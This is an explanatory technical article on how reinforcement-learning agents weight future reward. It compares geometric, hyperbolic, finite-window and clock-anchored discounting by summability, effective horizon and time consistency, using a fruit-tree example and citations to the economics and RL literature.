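# Geometric discounting and other ways to weight future reward in reinforcement learning

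## What does discounting do, and why does the choice of γ^t look arbitrary?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the largest total reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, end, and for these a plain total works well enough. Others, such as regulating the temperature of a building, have no last step, so the plain total can grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes now, 0.9 at the next step, and about 0.35 ten steps from now. This is called geometric discounting because each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. Economists call it exponential discounting.

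### A task that never ends

Suppose an agent owns a potted fruit tree. It can sell the tree for an immediate reward of 5 and nothing afterwards. Or it can plant the tree, which brings no reward at this step but lets the agent pick fruit worth 1 at every later step, forever. Once the tree is planted, the agent can also rest for a step, which brings a reward of 0 and leaves the tree unchanged.

This task has three states (potted tree, planted tree and no tree) and four actions (sell, plant, pick and rest). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "plant, then always pick". A policy can also involve chance, such as "plant, then toss a coin at every step and pick only on heads". The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends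 only on the current state and action.

The return is the weighted sum of all the rewards the agent receives, w_0 r_0 + w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + ..., where r_t is the reward at step t and the weight w_t is non-negative. The value of a policy in a state is the average return from following it from that state onwards.

If every weight is 1, an agent that stands before the planted tree and always picks receives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to pick receives half as much per step on average, and its total is also infinite. The first policy is clearly better, but the totals cannot be used to rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, state that two infinite values cannot be compared.

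Geometric weights restore the comparison. Write G for the discounted total of a constant reward of 1:

G = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + ...

Multiplying G by γ gives γG = γ + γ² + γ³ + ..., which is the same series without its first term, 1. So G − γG = 1, and G = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100. The agent that tosses a coin gets 5 and 50, so the better policy has the higher total in both cases.

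The step that solved the series, splitting off the first term and recognising the rest as a scaled copy of the whole, also yields the main tool of the field. QuantEcon, a teaching site for computational economics, applies it to a stream of uncertain payoffs: take out the present payoff, draw the discount factor in front of the remainder, and what stays inside the brackets is next period's valuation. The result is the Bellman equation. For the best policy in a Markov decision process it reads

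V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) the immediate reward for action a, and p(s′ | s, a) the probability that state s′ follows. For the planted tree it shrinks to V = 1 + γV, hence V = 10 when γ = 0.9. For the potted tree it compares 5, the proceeds of a sale, with γ times the value of a planted tree. An agent that knows one number per state can therefore choose well by looking a single step ahead, although the future it cares about has no end.

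### Two choices in one formula

Weighting future reward by γ^t involves two choices. The first is the shape of the weights, or how they fall as t grows. In the geometric shape, each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The second is the value of γ, which sets that proportion and therefore how far ahead rewards still carry significant weight.

Requiring a finite total determines neither the value of γ nor the geometric shape. If no reward is larger than some bound r_max, the return cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ), which is finite for every γ below 1, so the requirement rules out only γ = 1. A constant reward of 1 adds up to 2 when γ = 0.5 and to 10,000 when γ = 0.9999. Other weights also have finite sums, including t times γ^t and, counting from t = 1, 1/(t² + t). Dewanto and Gallagher list the second of these among several alternatives in a footnote and set them all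 aside because they lack the mathematical advantages of geometric discounting. This is a respectable argument from convenience, but it leaves open whether the geometric weights describe what anybody wants the agent to achieve.

The effect of γ is easiest to see when the weights are divided by their sum. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant changes no decision, so an agent with γ = 0.99 is not ten times better off than one with γ = 0.9 just because its weights add up to 100 instead of 10. The normalised weights add up to 1, like probabilities, and their average step is called the mean delay. For geometric discounting, the mean delay is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99 steps for γ = 0.99. Another measure of reach is the effective horizon, the number of steps within which a stated share of the weight lies. For half of the weight, it is 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and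 69 steps for γ = 0.99.

This reach determines what the agent does with its tree. A sale is worth 5 for any γ. Planting is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + ..., which equals γ/(1 − γ). Planting is worth more than a sale when γ/(1 − γ) > 5, which simplifies to γ > 5/6, or about 0.833.

| γ | Total for a constant reward of 1 | Steps that hold half of the weight | Worth of selling | Worth of planting | Better action |
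|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | sell |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | sell |
| 5/6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 | plant |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 5 | 99 | plant |

Every row describes the same tree and the same rewards, but the best decision about whether to keep the tree differs between rows. The total is finite in every row, so a designer who adopted discounting only to keep the sum finite has no reason to prefer one row to another. The best policy changes only at certain values of γ, however. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood (1966) with the finding that, when there are finitely many states and actions, the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, and one policy stays best throughout each interval. The tree has two such intervals, which meet at 5/6. Since 0.9 and 0.99 are both above 5/6, moving γ from one to the other multiplies the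 value of planting by eleven without changing what the agent does.

The shape of the weights affects an agent's choices even when their reach is fixed. Consider one agent with γ = 0.9 and another that gives full weight to each of the 19 steps from 0 to 18 and no weight to anything later. Both have a mean delay of 9 steps. If the choice is between 2 units of reward now and 3 units ten steps from now, the geometric agent values the later reward at 3 × 0.35, or about 1.05, and takes the 2, while the other agent waits for the 3. If the choice is between 2 units now and 100 units twenty steps from now, the geometric agent waits, because 100 × 0.12 is about 12, while the other takes the 2, because step 20 lies outside its window. Neither agent is more patient in both cases. An experiment that changes the shape and reach of the weights together therefore cannot show which of the two made the difference.

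### Where the formula came from

Economists studied how people weigh the present against the future for a century before they had the formula. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) starts with the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 explained saving by a mixture of concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later added that people imagine their future wants incompletely. In 1937, Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" replaced all these motives with a single number. In modern notation, his model weights satisfaction k periods ahead by (1/(1 + ρ))^k, where ρ is the discount rate, so γ = 1/(1 + ρ).

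According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person draws from income. Market behaviour at a single moment shows only which bundle of goods the person ranks higher, so he proposed observing how someone spreads a sum of money over time. To infer satisfaction from this spending, he had to assume how the person weighs later satisfaction against earlier, and he assumed a constant discount rate. Exponential discounting thus entered economics as a supporting assumption in a method for measuring utility.

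He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of this form, and he disavowed any connection between his utility and a concept of welfare. He also noticed that a person who discounts afresh from each new moment will still carry out the spending plan made at the start. Much of the later case for the formula rests on this property, though he introduced it as "a less important point" in a sentence that Fievet quotes.

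Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, and they report that no empirical research stood behind it. Tjalling Koopmans added to its prestige in 1960 by deriving it from a set of axioms, though he did not claim that the axioms were realistic. One of them requires that what a person consumes in one period not affect their preferences over what to consume in another. Samuelson objected in 1952 that yesterday's wine affects today's choice between wine and milk. This axiom concerns adding up utility across periods, so it would be just as doubtful under any other weights.

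These doubts are about people and apply only partly to machines. The designer of an artificial agent chooses what it maximises, so a formula that describes human choices badly may still be a sensible objective. But given this history, we can't assume that the formula once had a strong justification just because it is widely used.

Reinforcement learning also inherited the formula from dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in stages. Richard Bellman had studied discounted totals by 1957. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) gave the problem the form it still has. An observer looks at a system with finitely many states, perhaps once a day, and picks an action. The action brings an immediate income and a random move to the next state. A unit of income n days ahead is worth β^n, where β is the discount factor. Blackwell simply specifies β as part of the problem.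 He calls the undiscounted case, β = 1, substantially more difficult and approaches it as the limit of discounted cases. Ronald Howard had treated that case in 1960 using the average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. This measure needs no discounting, and it also distinguishes the two fruit pickers, who average 1 and 1/2.

### The reasons usually given

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a fixed γ has historically been used for practical reasons and that nobody has shown it to be suitable for general use. He supports this with an example in which an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. Pitis assigns a value of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, and gives further values to four routes that include jumps.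 With γ = 0.9, the rewards calculated from the values of the high path and the four mixed routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. No other γ below 1 fixes this if the three paths are the model's only states.

The numbers are invented, and one could object that no sensible person would hold such preferences. Pitis answers with axioms for rational planning that permit them, provided that the discount can vary with the state and action. He also proves that there is always a process with a fixed γ that gives the optimal policy its correct value, which weakens the objection to a fixed γ. The mismatch is in the values that a fixed γ gives to suboptimal policies.

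Four reasons for discounting recur in the literature. The most common is that discounting keeps the sum of future rewards finite. As the tree shows, this reason rules out γ = 1 but does not otherwise narrow the choice.

Interest is a stronger reason for geometric discounting where it applies. If money earns a constant rate i per step, a unit due in t steps is worth 1/(1 + i)^t today, so the discount is geometric with γ = 1/(1 + i). At γ = 5/6 the rate is 20 per cent, which explains the tie in the table. Someone who sells the tree for 5 and lends out the money at 20 per cent earns 1 per step for ever, the same as from the fruit. But the argument requires a constant rate and a reward that one can lend, so it doesn't apply to points in a video game.

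The third reason is that the task might end early. If it ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected geometrically discounted total. But real tasks may not end with the same probability at every step, and other patterns could favour other weights.

When the environment includes interest or a risk of this kind, γ is a fact about the environment that the designer has to find out. Otherwise, Dewanto and Gallagher call γ an artificial discount factor, which is part of the solution method. The fourth reason for discounting, that a lower γ makes learning faster and its estimates less noisy, applies here. It may well be true, but it concerns how the agent learns, not what the agent should achieve. A designer who wants as much fruit as possible in the long run, but trains the agent with γ = 0.8 to make learning smoother, gets an agent that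 sells the tree.

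## Which weightings keep an infinite return bounded?

The most common reason for discounting is that it keeps the return finite. Whether a weighting does this depends on W = w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + ..., the sum of its weights. If W is finite, the weights are summable.

If W is finite and every reward lies between −R and R, the reward at step t changes the return by at most R times w_t, so the whole return lies between −RW and RW. The return also converges, because rewards from step T onwards change it by at most R times the sum of the remaining weights, which shrinks to zero as T grows. When rewards are random, the expected return has the same bounds, because it is an average of returns that all lie between −RW and RW.

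If W is infinite, even a constant positive reward R makes the return infinite. After T steps the agent has collected R(w_0 + ... + w_(T−1)), which exceeds any given number if T is large enough.

Non-negative weights therefore keep the return bounded in every task with bounded rewards if and only if their sum is finite. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) imposes this condition so that the discounted value exists for any bounded sequence of rewards. It also assumes that the weights never increase, but the proof above does not need this. For example, the weights t times γ^t rise from 0 before they fall, but their sum is finite, so they also keep the return bounded.

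### A catalogue of weightings

| Weight at step t | Sum of all weights | Example | Bounded return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^t | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 for γ = 0.9 | yes |
| t γ^t | γ/(1 − γ)² | 90 for γ = 0.9 | yes |
| 1 for the first H steps, then 0 | H | 19 for H = 19 | yes |
| 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1/(1 + t)² | π²/6 | about 1.64 | yes |
| 1/(1 + t) | infinite | 7.5 after 1,000 steps | no |
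| (1 + kt)^(−b), with k > 0 | finite only for b > 1 | about 2.6 for k = 1, b = 1.5 | only for b > 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1,000 after 1,000 steps | no |

The method used for the geometric series also gives the second sum. If S = γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + ..., then γS = γ² + 2γ³ + ..., and subtracting gives S − γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by 1 − γ gives S = γ/(1 − γ)².

The weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)) are the weights 1/(t² + t) from the previous section, counted from step 0 instead of step 1. Each equals 1/(t + 1) − 1/(t + 2), so consecutive terms partly cancel and the infinite sum is 1. The weights 1/(1 + t)² are at most twice as large at every step, so their sum is also finite.

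For 1/(1 + t) and its powers, it helps to group the steps into blocks that double in length: step 0, steps 1 and 2, steps 3 to 6, and so on. Block m contains 2^m steps, and within it 1 + t runs from 2^m to 2^(m+1) − 1.

- With the weights 1/(1 + t), every weight in block m is larger than 1/2^(m+1). The block therefore adds more than 1/2. There are infinitely many blocks, so the sum is infinite.
- With the weights (1 + t)^(−b) and b > 1, every weight in block m is at most 2^(−bm). The block adds at most 2^m × 2^(−bm), which is (2^(1−b))^m. These bounds form a geometric series with a ratio below 1, so the sum is finite.

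Using a constant k other than 1 changes each weight by no more than a fixed factor, so it doesn't affect whether the sum is finite.

### Hyperbolic discounting fails the test

Psychologists introduced the weighting 1/(1 + kt), known as hyperbolic discounting, to describe how people choose between earlier and later rewards. The weights sum to infinity for every k. An agent that lives forever and weights its rewards this way assigns an infinite value to the planted tree whether it always picks the fruit or tosses a coin before each pick. It therefore cannot rank the two policies by their returns, which is the problem discounting was supposed to solve. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) remark in *Time Consistent Discounting* that hyperbolic discounting is the only frequently used weighting that is not summable.

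The failure is easy to overlook because the sum grows so slowly. The weights 1/(1 + t) add up to about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and only 14.4 after a million. In *UGAE*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023) call summability crucial for tasks that continue forever and less critical for tasks that end. They treat 10,000 steps as infinity so that they can compare hyperbolic discounting with other weightings. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated an agent that planned only 10 steps ahead under hyperbolic weights, so its calculations never involved the infinite sum. They note that the sum is finite only if the exponent b is above 1, although they kept b at 1 in those runs.

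Lattimore and Hutter recommend this change of exponent and correctly say that the new weights behave much like the old ones when b is close to 1. The drawback is that the weights still stretch very far into the future. For k = 1 and b = 1.1, they add up to about 10.6, close to the total of 10 for geometric discounting with γ = 0.9. The first 580 steps or so account for half of that 10.6, but reaching nine tenths takes nearly 6 billion steps. The agent's return is finite, but much of the weight can fall on rewards that come after an experiment ends.

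Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, also require b > 1 for endless tasks. Even then, the ratio of each weight to the one before it approaches 1, whereas the standard proof that repeated use of the Bellman equation converges needs the ratio to stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. One of their remedies is to cap the ratio. With the weights 1/(1 + t), the ratio rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. Capping it at 10/11 makes the weights hyperbolic up to step 10 and geometric from there on, with a sum of about 3.9. Another way to get a finite sum is to multiply the hyperbolic weights by geometric ones. The resulting weights, γ^t/(1 + t), are never larger than γ^t, and for γ = 0.9 they add up to about 2.6.

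### How far ahead the weights reach

Normalising the weights means dividing them by their sum, W, which must be finite. The normalised return is then the average reward at a step drawn at random, with the normalised weights as probabilities. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, normalise geometric discounting by multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the return, whatever the value of γ.

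For any summable weights, the formula for the mean delay is

mean delay = (0·w_0 + 1·w_1 + 2·w_2 + ...)/W

For geometric discounting, the numerator is γ/(1 − γ)² (from the catalogue) and W is 1/(1 − γ), so their ratio is γ/(1 − γ).

The first h steps hold a fraction 1 − γ^h of the total weight. For γ = 0.9, this fraction is 0.47 after six steps and 0.52 after seven, so the half-weight horizon is 7 steps. Hutter's formula, ln 2/ln(1/γ), gives 6.6, which rounds up to 7.

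Kwiatkowski and colleagues set the horizon at the step after which a share of 1/e, or about 37 per cent, remains, instead of one half. This takes 10 steps for γ = 0.9, which matches the common habit of calling 1/(1 − γ) the horizon. Kim and Lee make the remaining share a parameter, η. With rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond their horizon changes the normalised return by at most η. For γ = 0.9, a planner that looks 44 steps ahead therefore misjudges the normalised return of any policy by at most 0.01.

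The choice of share can decide which of two weightings looks more far-sighted.

| Weights | Mean delay | Steps that hold 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 for the first 19 steps, then 0 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| t γ^t, γ = 0.9 | 19 | 17 | 38 | 64 |
| 1/(1 + t)² | infinite | 1 | 6 | 61 |

Of the four weightings, 1/(1 + t)² is the most short-sighted by the half-weight measure, because the present step alone holds 61 per cent of the total weight. But it takes more steps than geometric discounting to accumulate 99 per cent of its weight. Its weights fall fast at first and then very slowly, so the distant steps hold little of the total weight but still make the mean delay infinite. A comparison between weightings of different shapes should therefore state which measure of reach it holds fixed.

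### Horizons that change with age

The formula so far covers an agent at step 0 and doesn't specify which weights the agent should use at a later step n. Delay-anchored weights depend only on the distance from the present, so the agent always gives w_0 to the current step, w_1 to the next, and so on. Clock-anchored weights are tied to fixed step numbers, so at step n the agent gives w_n to the current step, w_(n+1) to the next, and so on.

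For geometric discounting the two give the same decisions, because the list γ^n, γ^(n+1), ... is the original list multiplied by γ^n. The half-weight horizon for γ = 0.9 is 7 steps at any age. With 1/(1 + t)² the anchoring matters a great deal. Delay-anchored, the weights have a half-weight horizon of 1 step forever. Clock-anchored, they have one that grows:

| Current step n | Steps ahead that hold half of the remaining weight |
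|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 100 |
| 999 | 1,000 |

The reason is easiest to see with the similar weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)). By the cancellation used earlier, the total weight from step n onwards is 1/(n + 1). After another n + 1 steps, the remaining weight is 1/(2(n + 1)), half as much, so the horizon is always about as long as the agent's past.

This growth can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent with these weights gets the potted tree at step n and must sell it or plant it at once. A sale is worth 5/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Planting brings a reward of 1 at every step from n + 1 onwards, which is worth 1/(n + 2). Planting is better when n exceeds 4, so an agent that gets the tree at step 3 sells it and one that gets it at step 10 plants it.

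Hutter sees some appeal in such weights because they spare the designer from fixing a time scale. He adds that people seldom plan further ahead than about their current age. For the weights k^(−1−ε), where k is the agent's age in steps, counted from 1, and ε is positive, Hutter gives a half-weight horizon of roughly (2^(1/ε) − 1)k. This equals the agent's age for ε = 1 and three times its age for ε = 0.5. The designer must still choose ε, which sets the horizon as a multiple of the agent's age instead of a number of steps, and decide when to start counting.

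Clock-anchored horizons can also shrink. If the weights are 1 up to a fixed last step and 0 afterwards, the half-weight horizon is always half the time left. Kim and Lee point out that the horizon stays below a fixed limit at every age if the weights eventually fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence. They extend their results about a learning agent to such weights, but not to 1/(1 + t)², which falls too slowly even though its sum is finite.

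### Rewards that grow

The criterion assumes that no reward is larger than R. In a task with finitely many states and actions and a fixed reward for each combination, such a bound always exists. It may not exist if the number of states is infinite, as when the state includes a bank balance that can grow without limit.

Take a tree whose crop increases by one piece of fruit per step, so that r_t = t. Under geometric discounting, the return is γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + ..., which is γ/(1 − γ)², or 90 for γ = 0.9. This is the sum of the weights t γ^t again, because the product is the same whether the factor t comes from the reward or from the weight. Under 1/(1 + t)², step t contributes

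t/(1 + t)² = 1/(1 + t) − 1/(1 + t)²

The first part sums to infinity and the second to a finite number, so the return is infinite even though the weights are summable. The mean delay was infinite by the same calculation. In general, the return from r_t = t is W times the mean delay, and with weights of the form (1 + kt)^(−b) it is finite only if b is greater than 2.

Geometric discounting keeps the return finite even if the reward grows as t², t³ or any other fixed power of t, because each step's contribution is eventually close to γ times the previous one. The weighting t γ^t shares this advantage over 1/(1 + t)².

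Geometric discounting does not keep the return finite if rewards grow too fast. With γ = 0.9, a reward that starts at 1 and grows by 10 per cent per step gives a return of 100, because each contribution is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the previous one. If the reward grows by 12 per cent, the factor is 1.008 and the return is infinite. Any weighting that is positive at every step gives an infinite return for some rewards, because the rewards r_t = 1/w_t each contribute 1. Only weights that are zero from some step onwards keep the return finite for every sequence of rewards, and they ignore all rewards from that step on.

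### Finite returns without summable weights

A designer can also leave the weights at 1 and limit the task to at most T steps, so that the total cannot exceed RT. But Hutter observes that the lifetime is often unknown in advance, because people tend to decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does.

A task that is certain to end can still have an infinite expected return. Suppose the probability that the task is still running at step t is 1/(1 + t). This probability falls to zero, so the task eventually ends. But the expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, and so is the expected total of a constant reward. By contrast, if the task ends with a fixed probability of 0.1 after each step, the expected number of steps is 10.

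The total can also stay finite because the rewards themselves shrink. If the planted tree bore 1 unit of fruit, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, the unweighted total would be 10. Lattimore and Hutter allow weights with an infinite sum, including equal weights, provided that the expected value still to come shrinks to zero under every policy. They find it elegant to build all preferences about time into the environment, and they note that this covers more complex preferences than a list of weights can. Their reservation is that explicit weights let the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. Relying on shrinking rewards also gains less than it seems to, because a reward of 0.9^t with a weight of 1 contributes exactly as much as a reward of 1 with a weight of 0.9^t. Someone still has to choose how quickly the rewards shrink, and rewards of 1/(1 + t) shrink too slowly for their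 unweighted total to be finite.

In some tasks, the expected total reward is finite even without discounting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) discusses an agent whose reward is the information it gains about which environment it is in. If the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite, the expected total converges because the agent cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it had at the start.

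The remaining option is the average reward, which never exceeds R but may not converge. If the rewards are one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

### There is no slowest summable weighting

Between 1/(1 + t)², whose sum is finite, and 1/(1 + t), whose sum is not, one might hope to find a natural boundary, the most patient weighting that still gives a finite return. None exists. Take any summable weights that never become zero for good, and write W_t for the weight that remains from step t onwards. Define new weights v_t = w_t/√W_t. Since W_t shrinks to zero, v_t becomes larger and larger relative to w_t, so the new weights fall more slowly. Because w_t = W_t − W_(t+1), a little algebra gives

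v_t ≤ 2(√W_t − √W_(t+1))

Adding up these bounds cancels all the intermediate terms, so the new weights sum to at most 2√W. Because this sum is finite, the step can be repeated any number of times. For geometric discounting, each step replaces γ with its square root, so a γ of 0.9 becomes 0.949 after one step and 0.974 after two.

Requiring a bounded return therefore rules out hyperbolic and equal weights in endless tasks with constant rewards. Infinitely many other shapes meet the requirement, and each can be stretched to reach as far into the future as one likes, so an argument for γ^t in particular has to rest on some other property.

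## Why does only geometric weighting let an agent keep its plan without watching the clock?

An agent is time consistent if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best later. An agent with geometric weights is time consistent even if it forgets what step it is. A plan here is a policy that covers every state the agent might reach, so this holds even when something unexpected happens.

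An agent's time consistency depends on whether it anchors its weights to the clock or to the delay from the present. For example, an agent might give weight 1 to 19 steps and 0 to all later ones. A research team whose funding runs out after step 18 anchors these weights to the clock, so at step 10 it cares about only the nine steps from 10 through 18. A manager who always plans over 19 steps anchors them to the delay, and at step 10 cares about steps 10 through 28.

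D(s, t) is the weight that an agent at step s gives to a reward at step t. The manager's weights are D(s, t) = w_(t−s), and the team's are D(s, t) = w_t. Dividing all the team's weights by w_s gives the present a weight of 1 without changing any decision, so we can also write the team's weights as w_t/w_s.

### A preference that flips at a delay of nine

Moghimi and colleagues borrow an example from William Fedus and colleagues (2019), in which an agent chooses between $1 at some step and $1.10 one step later. Suppose the agent uses the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the number of steps from now until the reward.

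| Delay of the smaller reward | Worth of 1 | Worth of 1.1 one step later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.183 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | either |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.0524 | 1.1 |
| 365 | 0.00273 | 0.00300 | 1.1 |

When the smaller reward is d steps away, the agent prefers the larger one if 1.1/(2 + d) > 1/(1 + d), which simplifies to d > 9. So at step 0, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 at step 365 and 1.1 at step 366 plans to wait for the 1.1. At step 356 the smaller reward is nine steps away, and the agent is indifferent. From step 357 on it prefers the 1, even though only the time has changed.

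*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory findings that fit this pattern: people prefer 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks, but prefer 50 dollars in three years and three weeks to 20 dollars in three years. No geometric weighting produces both preferences, because someone who takes the 20 dollars now must have a weekly γ with γ³ below 0.4, and would then also take the 20 dollars in three years. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt), with t in weeks, produce both for any k above 0.5.

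Such answers show that the person discounts a three-week wait less when it lies further off. They don't show that the person will change plans unless the weights depend on the delay from the present. A person whose weights depend on clock time could give the same two answers on the same day and still wait for the 50 dollars when the three years are up.

### Why the ratio must be constant

The reversal is not a peculiarity of 1/(1 + t). Suppose the weights are positive and anchored to the delay, and the agent can have a reward x at delay k or a reward y at delay k + 1. It prefers to wait if w_(k+1) y > w_k x, that is, if

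y/x > w_k/w_(k+1)

The right-hand side is the premium the agent requires for waiting the extra step. One step later, the same two rewards lie at delays k − 1 and k, and the premium becomes w_(k−1)/w_k. If the two premiums differ, we can choose rewards whose ratio y/x lies between them. The agent then prefers to wait at one of the two moments but not at the other, so its preference reverses.

An agent that never reverses must therefore demand the same premium at every delay. So w_(k+1)/w_k is a constant, which we can call γ, and

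w_k = w_0 γ^k

For the weights 1/(1 + t), the premium is (k + 2)/(k + 1). It falls from 2 towards 1 as k grows, so the agent's preference reverses at some point whenever y/x is between 1 and 2.

Conversely, geometric weighting lets an agent keep its plan, even when it chooses between whole streams of rewards rather than just pairs. When the agent reaches step n, nothing it does next can change the earlier rewards. Restarting the geometric weights at step n multiplies the weights on all the remaining rewards by the same constant, so the plan that was best for those steps is still best. The same argument applies to average rewards when outcomes are random.

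The proof doesn't assume that the return is finite, so it allows γ = 1, since an agent that weights all rewards equally never reverses a preference, and even γ = 1.1. Only the requirement that the return be bounded forces γ below 1. The proof shows that the weights must be geometric, but it doesn't favour any value of γ between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine how far ahead the agent should look.

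The result goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), and Lattimore and Hutter extended it from continuous time to discrete steps. In 1960, Koopmans instead derived geometric discounting from axioms, which according to Pitis was the first such derivation. His central axiom, stationarity, concerns a person's preferences at one moment. If two streams begin with the same outcome, removing that outcome and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change their ranking. This rules out the answers about 20 and 50 dollars. Stationarity implies that the person will keep to a plan only if we also assume that their preferences about delays will be the same tomorrow as they are today.

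### Two properties that meet in one formula

Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, separate these ingredients. One property, multiplicativity, requires that for any step u between s and t

D(s, t) = D(s, u) D(u, t)

One property makes the weight of a distant reward the product of the weights over the two legs of the wait. The other, time homogeneity, requires D(s, t) to depend only on the delay t − s. If both hold, w_2 = w_1 w_1, w_3 = w_2 w_1 and so on, so every weight is a power of w_1. Ko and Huh work in continuous time, where the same argument gives D(s, t) = e^(−δ(t−s)) under mild regularity conditions. They state this with δ above 0, but, as with γ, the two properties alone would also allow weights that stay level or grow.

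| Weight given at step s to step t | Multiplicative | Depends only on delay | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ^(t−s) | yes | yes | keep its plan and ignore the clock |
| (1 + s)/(1 + t) | yes | no | keep its plan by watching the clock |
| 1/(1 + t − s) | no | yes | ignore the clock but not keep its plan |
| 1/(1 + k(s)(t − s)), with k(s) varying | no | no | neither |

The middle rows both use the weights 1/(1 + t), but one measures t from the present moment and the other from a fixed starting time. Hyperbolic discounting is therefore inconsistent only when t is measured from the present.

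The Bellman equation also depends on multiplicativity. Bellman's principle of optimality states that the remainder of a best plan is itself a best plan from the point where it begins. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains that this principle fails under hyperbolic weights because they do not satisfy the product rule. The paper also lists causes of inconsistency that geometric weights do not prevent, such as habits that alter later tastes and objectives that penalise the variance of an outcome.

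### Keeping a plan by watching the clock

With clock-anchored weights, the sum an agent maximises at step n is the tail of the sum it maximised at step 0. The agent judges the rest of its plan by the same weights it used to make the plan, so it has no reason to change it. This works for any positive weights under which the returns exist. Lattimore and Hutter proved the converse, that an agent is time-consistent in every environment only if its weights at each later step are the original weights for the remaining steps, up to a constant factor.

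The agent pays for this by needing to know the step number. With V_n(s) for the value of state s at step n, measured so that the present has a weight of 1, the Bellman equation becomes

V_n(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + (w_(n+1)/w_n) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_(n+1)(s′) ]

With geometric weights, the ratio of the next step's weight to the current step's is always γ, so V_n is the same for every n and the agent needs only one value per state. With the weights 1/(1 + t)², that ratio is 0.25 at step 0, 0.83 at step 9 and 0.98 at step 99, so the agent needs a new set of values at every step. The best action in a given state can also change with the step. Suppose an agent at step s gives a reward at step t the weight (1 + s)/(1 + t), and can choose between 1 now and 1.1 at the next step. It takes the 1 at step 3 but waits for the 1.1 at step 30, without ever going back on a plan.

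A computer program can keep track of time easily, but finding the numbers it needs for each step is harder. In a task that never ends, the agent meets step 30 only once, so it cannot learn by repetition what to do there. It must work out the answer from a model of the task or generalise from other steps. For general weights, Moghimi and colleagues avoid an endless list of numbers by assuming a known last step T and computing backwards from it. For endless tasks, they switch to geometric weights after some step, and from then on a stationary policy is enough.

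### What an inconsistent agent can do

A designer may still want weights that are not geometric and don't depend on clock time, for instance to model a person. The agent will then disagree with its later selves, and it can respond in three ways. A naive agent recomputes the best plan at each step and takes that plan's first action. A committed agent computes the best plan once and sticks to it. An equilibrium agent, which economists call sophisticated, predicts what its later selves will do from what they will want, then picks the best action given that prediction.

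*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) illustrates naive behaviour with a smoker who can quit at some cost or never quit and die painfully. The smoker procrastinates and never quits.

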